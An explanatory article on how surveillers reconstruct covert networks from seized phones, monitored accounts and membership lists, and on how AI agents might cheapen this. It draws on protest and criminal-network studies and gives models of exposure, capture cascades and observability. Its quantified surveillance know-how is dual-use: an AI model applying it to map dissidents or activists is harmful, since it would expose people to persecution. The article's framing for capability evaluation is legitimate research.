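# How AI agents change the cost of reconstructing covert social networks from partial captures

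## What is a covert network, and what is a partial capture?

A covert network is a set of people who deliberately hide their ties to one another from an authority or a rival. Drug traffickers and dissidents under repressive governments both form such networks. The surveiller is whoever tries to map the network, such as a police force, an intelligence agency, a contractor or sometimes a private actor. Surveillers usually begin with a partial capture, which is access to some but not all of the network's members, devices, accounts or records. They then attempt a reconstruction, using the partial capture to infer who the other members are and who has ties to whom. Much of this work consists of reading, searching and cross-checking, so AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own could change its cost. The work is dual-use, since it can help break up a trafficking ring or put peaceful protesters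 in prison.

### One phone from a group of 100

Suppose 100 people organise in secret, and police arrest one of them and open her phone. They find three group chats. The first has six participants, including her, and shows their phone numbers. The second has the same six participants plus 20 people who appear only under aliases. The third is a public channel with 2,000 subscribers, where the group announces its actions.

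The group is imaginary, but the two smaller chats are based on real ones. Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests*, interviewed 11 participants in the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020. One belonged to a six-person WhatsApp group whose members had met face to face, and to a 26-person Telegram group that included 20 people this protester had never met. WhatsApp identified contacts by phone number, while Telegram required a number to register but let users hide it from one another.

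The police in the example now know one member for certain. She is their seed, the known person from whom reconstruction starts. They also have five phone numbers and whatever messages she had not deleted.

The 20 half-known aliases are leads, or traces of possible members that nobody has yet matched to a person. A lead can turn out to belong to someone already known. Suffrage Resources' *Suffragette aliases*, which matches the false names of British campaigners for women's votes to their real ones, lists three aliases for Ethel Moorhead: Margaret Morrison, Edith Johnson and Mary Humphreys. An investigator who found all four names without such a list might well have counted four women. Phone numbers are also leads, since the person who pays for a number may not be the person who uses it.

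Ties, the relationships between members, are just as uncertain, because somebody has to decide which relationships count. If sharing a chat counts, the police have found 325 ties, one for every possible pair in the 26-person chat. If only meeting face to face counts, they have evidence for the 15 pairs among the six. The woman's degree, the number of ties she has, is therefore 25 or 5. Diviák (2022), in *Key aspects of covert networks data collection*, warns against inferring ties from shared membership, because belonging to the same group gives two people an opportunity to interact but does not establish that they did.

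Seventy-four members are in neither of the smaller chats. A hop is one step along a tie, so the woman's contacts are one hop from her and their contacts are two. Even on the generous count, the 74 are at least two hops away, and her phone holds nothing on them except perhaps some anonymous subscriptions to the public channel. The police also don't know that 74 people are missing from their data, since people conducting real surveillance rarely have a full list to check against.

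How much a second arrest would add depends on who is arrested. The six all know one another, so another phone from the six would mostly hold the same names. This tendency of a member's contacts to be in contact with one another is called clustering. The phone of a hub, a member with far more ties than most, would add more new names. In Hong Kong, the administrators of chat groups came close to being hubs. Albrecht and colleagues concluded that they acted as the leaders of officially leaderless protests, and that one administrator often ran several groups through different accounts. Most groups also had several administrators, so that if one was arrested, the others could remove that person's control.

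### What makes a network covert

Diviák defines covert networks by their members' aim of avoiding detection, but this definition does not specify what the members conceal. Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen (2025), in *In the Shadow of Silence*, point out that the literature is unclear about whether "covert" describes the people or the ties between them.

A network can be covert even when the police know who its members are. Mbabazi and Jensen (2026), in *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests*, studied Ugandan activists who oppose the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, mostly students whose protests drew about 20 people on average. Police had arrested all 11 of the protesters in the study at least once, and one recalled officers with files containing all their names. The activists could hardly hide that they were protesters, but they hid the date of the next protest, who was planning it,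 and where they slept. Networks can also be covert to different degrees. Brough, Jensen and Albrecht (2025), in *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement*, observed British climate activists who were torn between openness and secrecy.

*Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off* (Crossley, Edwards and colleagues, 2012) uses a stricter test for political movements. A movement is covert only if its members hide the details of their illegal acts from the authorities beforehand and try to stay anonymous afterwards to all but a select few. For most of their history, the suffragettes, the militant wing of the British campaign for women's votes, met only the first condition. They planned in secret but broke the law in order to be arrested, because trials brought publicity. They tried to stay unknown only in 1913 and 1914, when they turned to a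 sustained campaign of arson and bombing.

A network's legality is a poor guide to whether it is covert. *Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014) reviews a literature that applies the term "covert network" to terrorists, cocaine traffickers and youth gangs, but also to Freemasons, swingers and persecuted minorities. The literature also includes the Norwegian and Auschwitz undergrounds of the Second World War and the people who helped Jews during the Holocaust. One scheme in the review separates secrecy from legality, with German spies in Iraq as an example of a network that was covert and legal.

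Researchers disagree about whether such different groups have anything in common beyond secrecy. Januar and colleagues conclude that covert networks are in general neither distinctively sparser nor denser than others. This contradicts the popular assumption that covert networks are sparse because every tie is a risk and members give up some efficiency to avoid it. Density is the share of all possible ties that exist, and Oliver found values from 9% to 43% in studies of covert networks, with no agreement on what counts as sparse. Most ordinary social networks are sparse as well.

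The suffragettes are the best case for the opposing view, that covert networks are sparser. Crossley and colleagues used a Home Office file of 1,214 people who made 1,992 court appearances between 1906 and 1914, and counted two people as tied if they had stood trial together. The average number of ties per person ranged from 40 to 92 in the four earlier phases of the campaign and was 9 in the covert phase, when density was also at its lowest. Among the 75 activists who went to court both before and during the covert phase, the average number of ties to one another fell from 10 to about 3.

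This is a large effect, but secrecy may not be the only cause. Crossley and colleagues tie everyone in a trial to everyone else in it, so a march that ended in 60 arrests and a joint trial would give each marcher 59 ties, while an arson attempt by two women would give each of them one. The switch from marches to arson would have lowered the average even if nobody had become more careful about whom she knew. They caution that more of the women escaped arrest in the last phase and so never entered the file. They also found small, tight clusters, which their method partly creates.

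According to a rival view, a network's shape depends mainly on the work it does, whether or not it is secret. A protection racket, for example, needs more people in more frequent contact than a wholesale drug deal. This view seems right about density, at least, and a surveiller who expects every covert network to look like a set of isolated cells will sometimes be badly wrong. Covert networks do differ from others in how hard they are to observe. Januar and colleagues therefore define a covert network as one that researchers cannot survey directly, because they cannot expect honest answers. Its boundary is also blurred, because members have friends, relatives and colleagues who know nothing of the secret. Oliver notes that the relatives of terrorists often end up in published network graphs.

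### Kinds of capture

A surveiller who questions a member gets what that person remembers and is willing, or can be forced, to say. The answers can include things that no device records, such as who met whom in a back room and why, but they can also be false. The Ugandan protesters had to give police their identity details, address and occupation on arrest, and some invented a phone number or named only a general area. They also limited what each of them could give away. A core of four to seven people typically planned a protest, and protesters usually told only those they had recruited. Many kept their addresses from one another. "Now I do not know where anyone stays," one told Mbabazi and Jensen. A protester who does not know where the others live cannot reveal it under questioning.

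A seized device exposes records of the past, such as contacts, old messages and stored files. Kenyan police arrested the opposition politician Boniface Mwangi in July 2025. *Not Safe for Politics* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, presents evidence that someone used extraction tools from the company Cellebrite on his phone while it was in police custody. The extraction could have yielded messages, personal files, financial information and passwords, according to The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Finds Cellebrite Tool Used* (2026). Traces of the tool do not show what police went on to read. Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril* (2026) documents seven other cases, all from Jordan, where the authorities seized devices in the context of protests in support of Palestinians in Gaza.

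Police who seize a device cannot always get into it. When Hong Kong police arrested the activists Joshua Wong and Agnes Chow together, they opened Wong's iPhone, which had a four-digit passcode, but their tools failed on Chow's Google Pixel, according to Quartz's *Hong Kong's mass arrests give police access to phones*. The city's security secretary said police got into nearly 4,000 devices between June and November 2019. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist's Phone With Cellebrite* reports that Russian authorities broke into the iPhone of the activist Andrey Pivovarov but apparently not his MacBook.

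Someone monitoring an account sees who contacts whom, and when, from the time monitoring begins for as long as the members keep using the account. They see only what passes through that medium. Diviák notes that a record of phone calls leaves out everything people say in person. Large groups are easy to monitor, but the information gained is shallow. All the Hong Kong interviewees assumed that police were reading the big public Telegram groups, and relied on aliases for protection there.

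A membership list can name many people, but it doesn't show who knows whom, and in an open group a name on it proves very little. In June 2019 Hong Kong police arrested Ivan Ip, a 22-year-old student who helped run a Telegram group. He said officers made him unlock his phone and export the list of members, which ran to between 20,000 and 30,000 people, according to Global Voices' *In Hong Kong, authorities arrest the administrator of a Telegram protest group* (2019). Police confirmed the arrest of a 22-year-old man without giving details, according to Reuters' *Fate of 24 arrested Hong Kong protesters hangs in balance* (2019), and did not respond to a request for comment on Ip's account. Ip said officers also downloaded data from the phone and asked him how the group worked, so one arrest produced three kinds of capture.

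A partial capture of any kind loses value over time as the network's members take precautions. Euronews (2019) reported that Naida Lam, a 20-year-old student, left her Telegram group and changed all her privacy settings after hearing that the administrator of a different group had been arrested. Albrecht and colleagues found that some groups routinely took such precautions. Members checked on each other during protests, and if someone stopped answering, an administrator removed that person from the chat and deleted the messages.

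### Five steps from a capture to a list of names

Reconstruction breaks down into five steps, which differ in what they demand of the surveiller.

1. Gain access to a person's testimony, a device, an account or a list. With Chow's phone, Hong Kong police got no further than this.
2. Extract leads, by going through the material for every trace of a possible member. The woman's phone yields five numbers and 20 aliases before anyone has read a message.
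3. Match leads to people. This includes working out that several aliases belong to one person, as with Ethel Moorhead.
4. Choose whom to pursue next. Time, staff and legal authority are limited, and another of the six would add less than an administrator.
5. Verify, by looking for independent evidence that a person really is a member and not a cousin, a journalist or a curious subscriber.

Each newly identified member can serve as another seed, and the steps begin again.

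Precision and recall measure how well the result matches the truth. Precision is the share of named people who are members, and recall is the share of members whom the surveiller has named. If the police name 40 people and 30 of them belong to the group of 100, precision is 75% and recall is 30%. It is easy to raise one at the expense of the other. If 50 members subscribe to the public channel and the police name all 2,000 subscribers, recall rises to 50%, but precision falls to 2.5% and 1,950 people come under false suspicion. That precision is too low for a prosecutor who has to convince an independent court, but perhaps not for a government that mainly wants to frighten people.

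An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out many steps with tools such as search, with little human direction. Its uplift is how much it improves results or lowers cost compared with the user's best alternative. Uplift therefore depends partly on the user. An agent that only matches an intelligence agency's existing software and staff gives the agency no uplift, but it might give a great deal to a private actor who has neither. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. For reconstruction, such a test cannot just count the members an agent finds, because an agent that named every subscriber to the channel would find 50 of them.

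## How far can one capture reach into a network?

Mathematicians and economists have modelled how many members a single capture exposes and how far a chain of captures can run. They mostly had terrorists and drug traffickers in mind, but the same equations apply to dissidents. How much a single capture reveals depends on the shape of the network, as does how much a surveiller gains by getting better at following ties.

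### What one member exposes

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, measured how well a network's structure keeps its members hidden. Suppose the surveiller finds member i, who has dᵢ ties in a network of n people. The fraction of the network that stays hidden is

uᵢ = (n − p·dᵢ − 1) / n

where p, the link detection probability, is the chance that finding a member also exposes any given contact of that member. The 1 stands for the member the surveiller has already found. The secrecy of the whole network, S, is the average of these fractions, with each member weighted by αᵢ, the probability that the surveiller finds that member first:

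S = Σ αᵢuᵢ

In a network of 20 people with four ties each, finding one member exposes each of that member's contacts with probability p. If p is 1, the capture exposes all four contacts, and 15 of the 20 people, or 75%, stay hidden. If p is 0.25, it exposes one contact on average, and 90% stay hidden.

Better analysis could raise p, which depends largely on what the surveiller can do with the material, while the number of ties depends on the group's habits. The woman in the earlier example had 25 ties in a group of 100, counting everyone in her two smaller chats. If police can put names to the five phone numbers on her phone but to none of the 20 aliases, p is 0.2 and 94 members stay hidden. If they can also match every alias on the same phone, p is 1 and 74 stay hidden. The measure never counts those 74 as exposed, however good the analysis, because it stops after one hop.

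If the surveiller is equally likely to find any member first, S depends only on how many ties the network has and not on how they are arranged. The most secret network would then have no ties at all, and it could do nothing. Lindelauf and colleagues therefore weighed secrecy against a measure of how easily members can communicate. Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, give it as

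I = n(n − 1) / Σ ℓᵢⱼ

where ℓᵢⱼ is the number of hops between members i and j, and the sum runs over every pair in both directions. I equals 1 when everyone has a tie to everyone else, and it falls as messages have to travel further. The best network has the highest product of S and I.

Lindelauf and colleagues showed that when every member is equally likely to be found first, the best network is always either a complete network or a star. In a complete network, every member has a tie to every other. In a star, one central member has a tie to each of the others, who have no ties to one another. For 20 people, the product at p = 0.25 is 0.71 for the complete network and 0.49 for the star. At p = 0.75, it is 0.24 for the complete network and 0.46 for the star. The two products are equal at p = 0.5, whatever the size of the group. A group that faces a surveiller with poor analysis can let all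 its members know one another, but it has a reason to stop once the surveiller can follow more than half of its ties.

The star scores well partly because the centre is assumed to be no easier to find than anyone else, which is seldom realistic. Lindelauf and colleagues also considered a surveiller who is more likely to find members with more ties. In a star of 20 people, the centre is then found first about a third of the time. If p is 1, finding the centre exposes everyone, and the star's secrecy falls from 0.86 to 0.59. The best structures under this assumption are rings and wheels with some extra ties.

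Chuang and D'Orsogna report an estimate for a cell in which everyone knows everyone and the capture of one member exposes all. If surveillance has a chance p of detecting each tie, it will very probably detect a cell of more than about 1/(2p²) people. This threshold is 50 people at p = 0.1 and 12 or 13 at p = 0.2, so doubling the chance of detecting a tie cuts the threshold to a quarter.

### Why members know anything about one another

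Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, explain why members of a criminal group share information even though they would be safest telling each other nothing. The group cannot take its members to court for breaking a promise. But if one member tells another where he lives, the second can punish the first for letting the group down, and that threat makes the first more likely to cooperate. It also means that police who catch the second member will catch the first too. The first member's own arrest exposes nobody unless someone has confided in him.

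One example network has four members, A, B, C and D. Police have a 1/4 chance of catching A directly, the same chance of catching B, and a chance β, which is at least 1/4, of catching each of C and D. The group gains 1 for each member who confides in someone and loses 2 for each member caught.

If A confides in B, the group loses more only when police catch B and would otherwise have missed A. The expected additional loss is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. This is less than the benefit of 1, so A should confide in B, and by the same reasoning B should confide in A.

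C can confide in A, B or D. If C chooses D, the extra loss arises when police catch D and miss C, so it is 2β(1 − β). It makes no difference whether C chooses A or B, because each holds the other's information and the arrest of one exposes both. The chance that police catch at least one of them is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16, so the extra loss is 2 × 7/16 × (1 − β).

Both costs have the factor 2(1 − β), so the choice depends only on whether β is below 7/16. At β = 0.30, confiding in D costs 0.42 and confiding in the first pair costs 0.61, so the group should split into two separate pairs. At β = 0.60, confiding in D costs 0.48 and confiding in the first pair costs 0.35, so C and D should both confide in A or B, who becomes a hub.

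How many people an arrest exposes depends on the network's structure. In separate pairs, any arrest exposes exactly one other person. In the hub structure, arresting C or D exposes nobody else, while arresting A or B exposes the whole group. A surveiller who mostly catches the careless members of a hub network could make many arrests and learn very little.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac extend the result to larger groups and let the police decide whom to watch. If police watch everyone equally, the group does best when members share information in pairs or not at all. If police watch some members much more than others, the group does best to concentrate its information in the one or two people they watch least. Watching everyone equally works best for the police if it makes sharing too dangerous to be worthwhile. Otherwise, they do better to ignore one member and divide their attention among the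 rest. The group may then make that member its hub, but the hub has less reason to cooperate because nobody holds information that could be used to punish the hub.

In this model the police want to make the group less productive, not to map it. The member they leave alone may be the one whose phone would expose everybody. A surveiller who wants names would have to identify and target that member instead.

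The best structure also changes if police catch people through their illegal acts. A member who commits no crimes is then safe, so the others can confide in them at no extra risk. Baccara and Bar-Isaac see a resemblance to real groups. Police have traditionally pursued mafias through their daily business, and mafias are thought to shield a few well-informed leaders. Terrorists preparing an attack may do nothing illegal for months, so police have to watch individuals, and terrorists seem to organise in cells. The resemblance is only suggestive, because it rests on general impressions of two kinds of group that differ in many other ways.

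A group may care most about protecting its leader. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2019), in *A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks*, studied a seeker who can see every tie in the network but does not know which position the leader occupies. The seeker inspects one member and finds the leader if the leader is that person or a direct contact. In a ring of n people, where everyone has two neighbours, the chance of success is 3/n. It drops to 2/n if half the members form a connected core, each core member has one contact outside it, and the leader hides among those outside. For 20 people, the chances are 15% and 10%, so even a complete map of the ties gives this seeker a poor chance if it doesn't identify the members.

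### When one capture leads to the next

Police who identify a contact may arrest that person, search their phone and identify more people. *Optimizing topological cascade resilience based on the structure of terrorist networks* (Gutfraind, 2009) models such chains with an epidemic model. The capture of one member leads to the capture of each contact with probability τ, the onward-capture probability. Each captured contact puts their own contacts at the same risk, and the chain ends when there are no new captures.

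Gutfraind defines a network's resilience, R, as the share of the other members who survive such a chain on average, when it starts from a member chosen at random. Efficiency, W, is the average of 1/ℓ over all pairs of members, so a pair in direct contact counts as 1 and a pair two hops apart counts as 1/2. The overall score, or fitness, is

F = rR + (1 − r)W

where r sets how much weight resilience gets.

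Chains of captures make dense networks far riskier for their members than the one-hop measure suggests. In a complete network of 20 people with p = 0.2, finding one member exposes about four of the other 19, and Lindelauf and colleagues' measure favours the complete network over the star. But if each captured person's contacts also face a 0.2 chance of capture, the chain will usually take nearly the whole group. A star of 20 people loses only about one member beyond the first. Two people on its edge are connected only through the centre, so the chance of a chain passing from one to the other is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

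Gutfraind compared three real covert networks with ordinary ones such as a university's email traffic and collaborations between scientists. One was the Francs-tireurs et Partisans (FTP), a French underground organisation in the Second World War. Its basic unit was a combat group of two small teams, one run by the leader and the other by a lieutenant who took over if the leader was captured. Three groups made a section, three sections a company and three companies a battalion. The other two carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 in the United States and the Madrid train bombings of March 2004.

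| Network | Members | Ties | Average ties per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP | 174 | 300 | 3.4 |
| 9/11 | 62 | 152 | 4.9 |
| Madrid | 70 | 240 | 6.9 |

When resilience was weighted slightly more than efficiency, the three covert networks scored higher than the ordinary ones until τ passed 0.6. The 9/11 and Madrid networks scored very well below a τ of about 0.2, but their scores then fell quickly because chains began to reach a large part of the membership. The FTP's small units suited it better to an intermediate level of risk, but they also created long lines of communication, which lowered its score when τ was very low.

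Three networks are a small sample, and nobody observed any of them directly. The 9/11 and Madrid data come from press reports, and Gutfraind rebuilt the FTP from a historical account. If journalists missed some ties, the real networks were more exposed than they are in the model. Gutfraind also suggests that the tighter security after 2001 would probably have stopped the 9/11 attacks, since the authorities had captured some of the members beforehand but did not question them in time to find the rest. A model of τ cannot confirm that guess, but the guess does point to a limit on any chain of captures, which have to happen soon enough to matter.

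A higher risk of capture can sometimes make a denser network the better design. When efficiency had slightly more weight than resilience, some of the best designs became denser again at high values of τ, because preventing chains of captures would have meant losing too much communication. Gutfraind compares this with non-violent movements that organise openly under severe repression, accepting the danger in return for easier recruitment.

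### Where chains take off

A short derivation shows why the deterioration is so sudden. Let z be the mean degree, and let κ be the average number of further ties that a contact has, apart from the tie that led to them. The first captured member leads to zτ others on average. Each of those leads to κτ more, and so does each person captured after them. The expected total, including the first member, is

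1 + zτ + zτ(κτ) + zτ(κτ)² + … = 1 + zτ / (1 − κτ)

as long as κτ is below 1. When κτ reaches 1, each new capture leads on average to at least one more, and the sum no longer has a limit. The threshold is therefore τ = 1/κ. Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, derived the same formula for outbreaks of disease. It holds for a very large network with ties placed at random, where closed triangles are so rare that every tie leads to somebody new.

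If z and κ are both 4, the threshold is 0.25, and the expected chain grows as follows.

| τ | Expected number captured |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 1.7 |
| 0.15 | 2.5 |
| 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.24 | 25 |

The same improvement in a surveiller's methods can therefore have very different effects. Raising τ from 0.10 to 0.12 adds about a quarter of a person to the average chain, while raising it from 0.20 to 0.22 adds more than three. An estimate of what AI agents add needs to include how close the network was to its threshold before anyone used them.

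Above the threshold, a capture may still lead nowhere, or it may set off a chain that takes a large share of the network. An equation in *Epidemic spreading and control strategies in spatial modular network* (2020) gives that share for random ties. With an average of four ties per member, it is 31% at τ = 0.30 and 80% at τ = 0.50. *Percolation in clustered networks* (Miller, 2009) explains that the chance of a first capture setting off such a chain equals the share the chain takes. At τ = 0.30, about seven first captures in ten would lead nowhere, and the other three would each take nearly a third of the members.

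These figures count captures, but reconstructing a network only requires identifying its members. Suppose police can identify 80% of a captured member's contacts but can arrest only a quarter of those they identify, because the rest live abroad or there is too little evidence. Then τ is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, and the average chain in the table has five captures. Over that chain, police identify 17 people, including the five captured. A surveiller who can read accounts remotely might not need to arrest anyone to continue, and τ would then be close to p.

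### Hubs, triangles and small groups

How ties are distributed among members matters more than how many there are. In a network where 90% of members have two ties and 10% are hubs with 22, the average is still four, but following a tie leads to a hub, with 21 further contacts, more than half the time. This raises κ to 12 and lowers the threshold to 0.08.

Clustering has the opposite effect, because many ties lead back to people the surveiller has already found. Miller compared networks made of triangles with otherwise similar networks that had none, and proved that triangles raise the threshold and shrink the chains. Miller also explained why clustering had seemed to help outbreaks spread in other studies. Their method of building networks had the side effect of tying well-connected people mostly to each other, which lowers the threshold by itself.

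The table shows the threshold for five networks, each averaging four ties per member. The first three figures come from the formula above and the fourth from Miller's equations. The last comes from simulations of a million-person grid in *Epidemic spreading and control strategies in spatial modular network*.

| Arrangement of ties | Threshold τ |
|---|---|
| 10% of members have 22 ties, the rest have two | 0.08 |
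| Ties placed at random | 0.25 |
| Everyone has exactly four ties, without triangles | 0.33 |
| Everyone belongs to two triangles | 0.40 |
| Square grid, each person tied to four neighbours | 0.50 |

A surveiller with a τ of 0.3 would set off large chains in the first two networks and only short ones in the others. The average number of ties is often the easiest thing to estimate, but it gives no information about which case applies.

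Clustering makes less difference when people have many contacts. *Spread of infectious disease through clustered populations* (Miller, 2008) tested this on a simulated version of Portland, Oregon, with about 1.6 million people. Clustering slowed an outbreak's early growth, but it noticeably changed the final size only where people typically had few contacts or the clustering was very strong. The covert networks that Gutfraind studied averaged three to seven ties per person, so clustering probably matters for them. It would offer much less protection to a movement whose members each belong to several large chat groups.

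The basic formula also assumes that each tie is captured or missed independently, but a locked phone comes closer to yielding either all its contacts or none. Suppose police can open one phone in five and then capture all the contacts on it. The average τ is still 0.20, and the average chain in a large random network is still five people. But four arrests in five now lead to nobody else, and the fifth leads to a chain of 21 people on average. Miller found that such differences between individuals strongly reduce the chance that an outbreak takes off. Results can therefore vary greatly by chance around the same average τ, and a few well-documented successes may give a misleading idea of what a typical seizure yields.

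The threshold is less sharp in small groups. A chain of 25 people is impossible in a group of 20, and even in a group of 100 the chain soon runs out of new members to reach. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, in *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold*, studied a population in which anyone can infect anyone. At the threshold, the average outbreak grew only with the cube root of the population, and the largest outbreaks with the square of that cube root. For 100 people, those figures are about 5 and 22. These growth rules do not give exact sizes, but they suggest that the 25 captures predicted at τ = 0.24 are far too many for a group of 100.

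The threshold also becomes a range, which Ben-Naim and Krapivsky estimate is wider for smaller populations. A rough application of their estimate to 100 people with κ = 4 gives a range of τ from about 0.2 to 0.3. Many protest groups and criminal rings are this small. Better analysis would still expose more of each group, but gradually, without the sharp jump that the formula predicts for very large networks.

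### Members who know that someone has been caught

All these models assume that no one else reacts while the surveiller works through the ties. Real members react when they hear about an arrest, as the Hong Kong administrators did when they removed people who stopped answering. Suppose τ is 0.24 for the first member's contacts, but word then spreads and precautions halve it for all later contacts. With z and κ at 4, the expected chain shrinks from 25 people to 2.8. To get the longer chain, the surveiller has to finish each round before the warning arrives. Speed can therefore matter as much as thoroughness, and faster analysis could help a surveiller even if it found nothing a patient human analyst would have missed.

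Some groups prepare for arrests. During the Algerian war of independence, the military command of the National Liberation Front in Algiers consisted of separate branches that communicated only with the network's chief, according to *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (2013). The 9/11 group instead held meetings that briefly connected distant parts of its network, after which those ties went dormant. Monitoring current messages would not reveal a dormant tie, but evidence of it may well survive in old messages or travel records, so a surveiller who seizes a device could still find it.

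Other groups change only under pressure. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe how al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist group, created spin-off groups and moved more of its communication online after its leader left the country. Al-Qaeda gave up much of its central command after 2001. Over a decade, the ties within its cells became sparser and their communication less frequent.

Groups that feel safe may instead add ties. One analysis in the same review looked at the cells behind five attacks in South East Asia and the Madrid bombings. All of them grew denser as the attack approached, and they did not seem to reorganize much for secrecy. Changing who talks to whom takes time and effort that members would rather spend on the operation. The analysts concluded that the authorities might do well to let a group feel secure while its ties multiply and then act against all of it at once. Their conclusion fits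 the models, since every added tie raises κ. But waiting risks other people's lives when the group is planning an attack, and a government could use the same tactic against a protest movement.

*The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) presents the most detailed model of how networks adapt. The model is based on Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 on criminals, their roles and their ties. In the simulation, each person repeatedly decides whether to take part in crime and whom to have ties with, weighing the expected benefits against the drawbacks. The researchers adjusted the model until it produced networks like those in the police data, then simulated arrests by cutting people off from the network.

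Many of the simulated networks returned to their earlier state after arrests, especially when the arrests were random. Arresting people who connected otherwise distant members reduced crime the most, but that effect also faded. In some runs, crime increased while the number of ties fell, which the researchers call "criminal opacity amplification". A surveiller whose arrests had this result would face a more active group and learn less from the next captured phone.

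However, the simulation does not include anyone trying to map the network. Van Elteren and colleagues treat a network with fewer ties as less visible, which is reasonable under Lindelauf and colleagues' measure but leaves out p. A sparser group could still become easier to map if its members moved their remaining conversations onto a channel the police could read.

One real-world example is Operation Venetic, in which French, British and Dutch authorities made more than 800 arrests in 2020. Within months Dutch police reported huge drug seizures in Rotterdam, and the British drug market soon recovered to record levels. This shows that the trade survived, but not that the same people rebuilt the same networks, since competitors could have taken over the business. Large seizures can also reflect good policing.

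Breaking up an established group may be harder than preventing one from forming. *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2024) describes an earlier model in which the cost of crime rises step by step. With one setting for how often people misjudge their interests, existing organisations held together until the cost reached about 56% of the benefit. After they collapsed, new ones formed only once the cost had fallen well below that level.

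Removing the best-connected members does not necessarily destroy a group either. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* (2009) reports that networks that balance secrecy against communication are resilient to such targeted captures. The surviving network may look quite different from the one the surveiller had mapped. A record of who reports to whom may therefore be out of date soon after the first arrests, though a list of members can stay useful for years.

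## How much of a real network is visible from a few compromised people?

A surveiller who has compromised a few members of a network, through a seized phone, a monitored account or an order to a phone company, can see part of the network around them. This doesn't require a chain of further captures, which would depend on arrests, warnings and luck. The visible share of the network is called its observability. It limits what anyone can learn from the captured material alone, because neither a human analyst nor an AI agent can extract a tie that left no trace there.

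### Visible ties and visible people

*Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age* (Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2018) defines edge observability as the share of a network's ties that the surveiller can see, and node observability as the share of its people, counting the compromised ones. At one hop, a compromised person reveals all their contacts and their own ties to them, but not the ties among those contacts. Radaelli and colleagues assumed that everyone is equally likely to be compromised, which fits a malicious app better than a police investigation.

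Suppose the surveiller compromises c people at random in a network of n. A tie stays hidden only if the people at both ends escape. The first escapes with probability (n − c)/n. The c compromised people are then all among the other n − 1, so the second escapes with probability (n − 1 − c)/(n − 1). The expected share of visible ties is therefore

1 − ((n − c)/n) × ((n − 1 − c)/(n − 1))

In a network of 100 people, compromising one person exposes 2% of the ties on average, and compromising ten exposes 19%. These averages don't depend on how the ties are arranged, because each tie connects two people and so has the same chance of being exposed.

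Only the average is fixed, though. In a star of 100 people, capturing the centre exposes all 99 ties, while capturing anyone else exposes just one. The average is still 2%, but 99 times out of 100 the surveiller sees only about 1%.

The number of visible people does depend on how many ties they have. A member with d ties stays unseen only if all the compromised people come from the n − 1 − d others who are not her contacts. The chance that the surveiller sees her is

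1 − C(n − 1 − d, c) / C(n − 1, c)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. With ten of 100 people compromised, that chance is 35% for a member with four ties and 95% for one with 25. If everyone has four ties, the surveiller can see about 42 people, including the ten. If everyone has 25, the figure is 96. In both cases 81% of the ties remain hidden, so a nearly complete list of members can come with a very poor map of who knows whom.

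*Detrimental network effects in privacy* (Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the same study, compared the formula with the Cambridge Analytica case. The company collected data through a Facebook app that also took information about the friends of anyone who installed it. From 270,000 installations and the spread of friend counts, the formula predicted 68.0 million visible profiles in the United States, and Facebook reported 70.6 million. The match is close, but it is one case, and the researchers had to adjust friend counts from 2011 to fit 2014.

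They also calculated that a cap of 500 friends would have affected 17% of users and lowered the visible share only from 33% to 31%. A cap of 250 would have affected about half of all users and still left 24% visible. Limiting a few very well-connected people does little against one-hop surveillance, because most of the exposure comes from people with ordinary numbers of friends.

### The second and third hops

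At two hops, the surveiller also sees all the ties of each compromised person's contacts. A tie is then visible if the surveiller has compromised either end or any contact of either end. Call the number of such people m. The chance that the tie is visible is

1 − C(n − m, c) / C(n, c)

At one hop, m is 2 for every tie, which gives back the earlier formula. At two hops, m depends on how many contacts the two people in the tie have and how many they share. At three hops, the contacts of those contacts count as well.

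The table applies this formula to three imaginary networks. Each has 100 people and 200 ties, and the surveiller has compromised ten people at random. In the third network, each of the 90 ordinary members has ties to two of the ten hubs.

| Arrangement | Ties visible at one hop | At two hops | At three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate cells of five, where all know one another | 19% | 42% | 42% |
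| Four ties each, with no short loops | 19% | 58% | 96% |
| Ten hubs with 22 ties, 90 members with two | 19% | about 95% | nearly 100% |

In the cells, m is 5 at two hops and doesn't grow with more hops, because the ties lead nowhere else. In the second network, m is 8 at two hops and 26 at three. In the third, m is already about 24 at two hops, because nearly every tie has a hub at one end. A random set of ten people will almost certainly include someone in contact with any given hub.

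Hubs do not help the surveiller until the second hop. At one hop, the surveiller sees about 34 people in the third network, compared with 42 in the other two, because several compromised members tend to be connected to the same hubs.

Radaelli and colleagues found a similar order in simulated networks of 250 people. At two and three hops, networks with hubs were the most observable, followed by random networks and then highly clustered ones.

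### A phone network of 1.4 million people

Radaelli and colleagues measured observability in four weeks of call and text records from 1.4 million customers of one phone company, who had 6 million ties to one another. With a random 1% of customers compromised, the formula gives 2% of ties at one hop. Two hops exposed 32% of ties with one week of records and 46% with all four weeks. Three hops exposed 84% and 98%, respectively.

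These percentages count pairs of people in contact, not calls, although the paper describes them as shares of all communications. Two hops exposed 24% of a typical uncompromised customer's ties over a week and 36% over a month.

Records that cover a longer period reveal more of the network because ties accumulate. A number that someone dialled once in the first week can still lead to other people in the fourth. Members who delete their messages every few days limit the history on their own phones, but this doesn't shorten the phone company's records.

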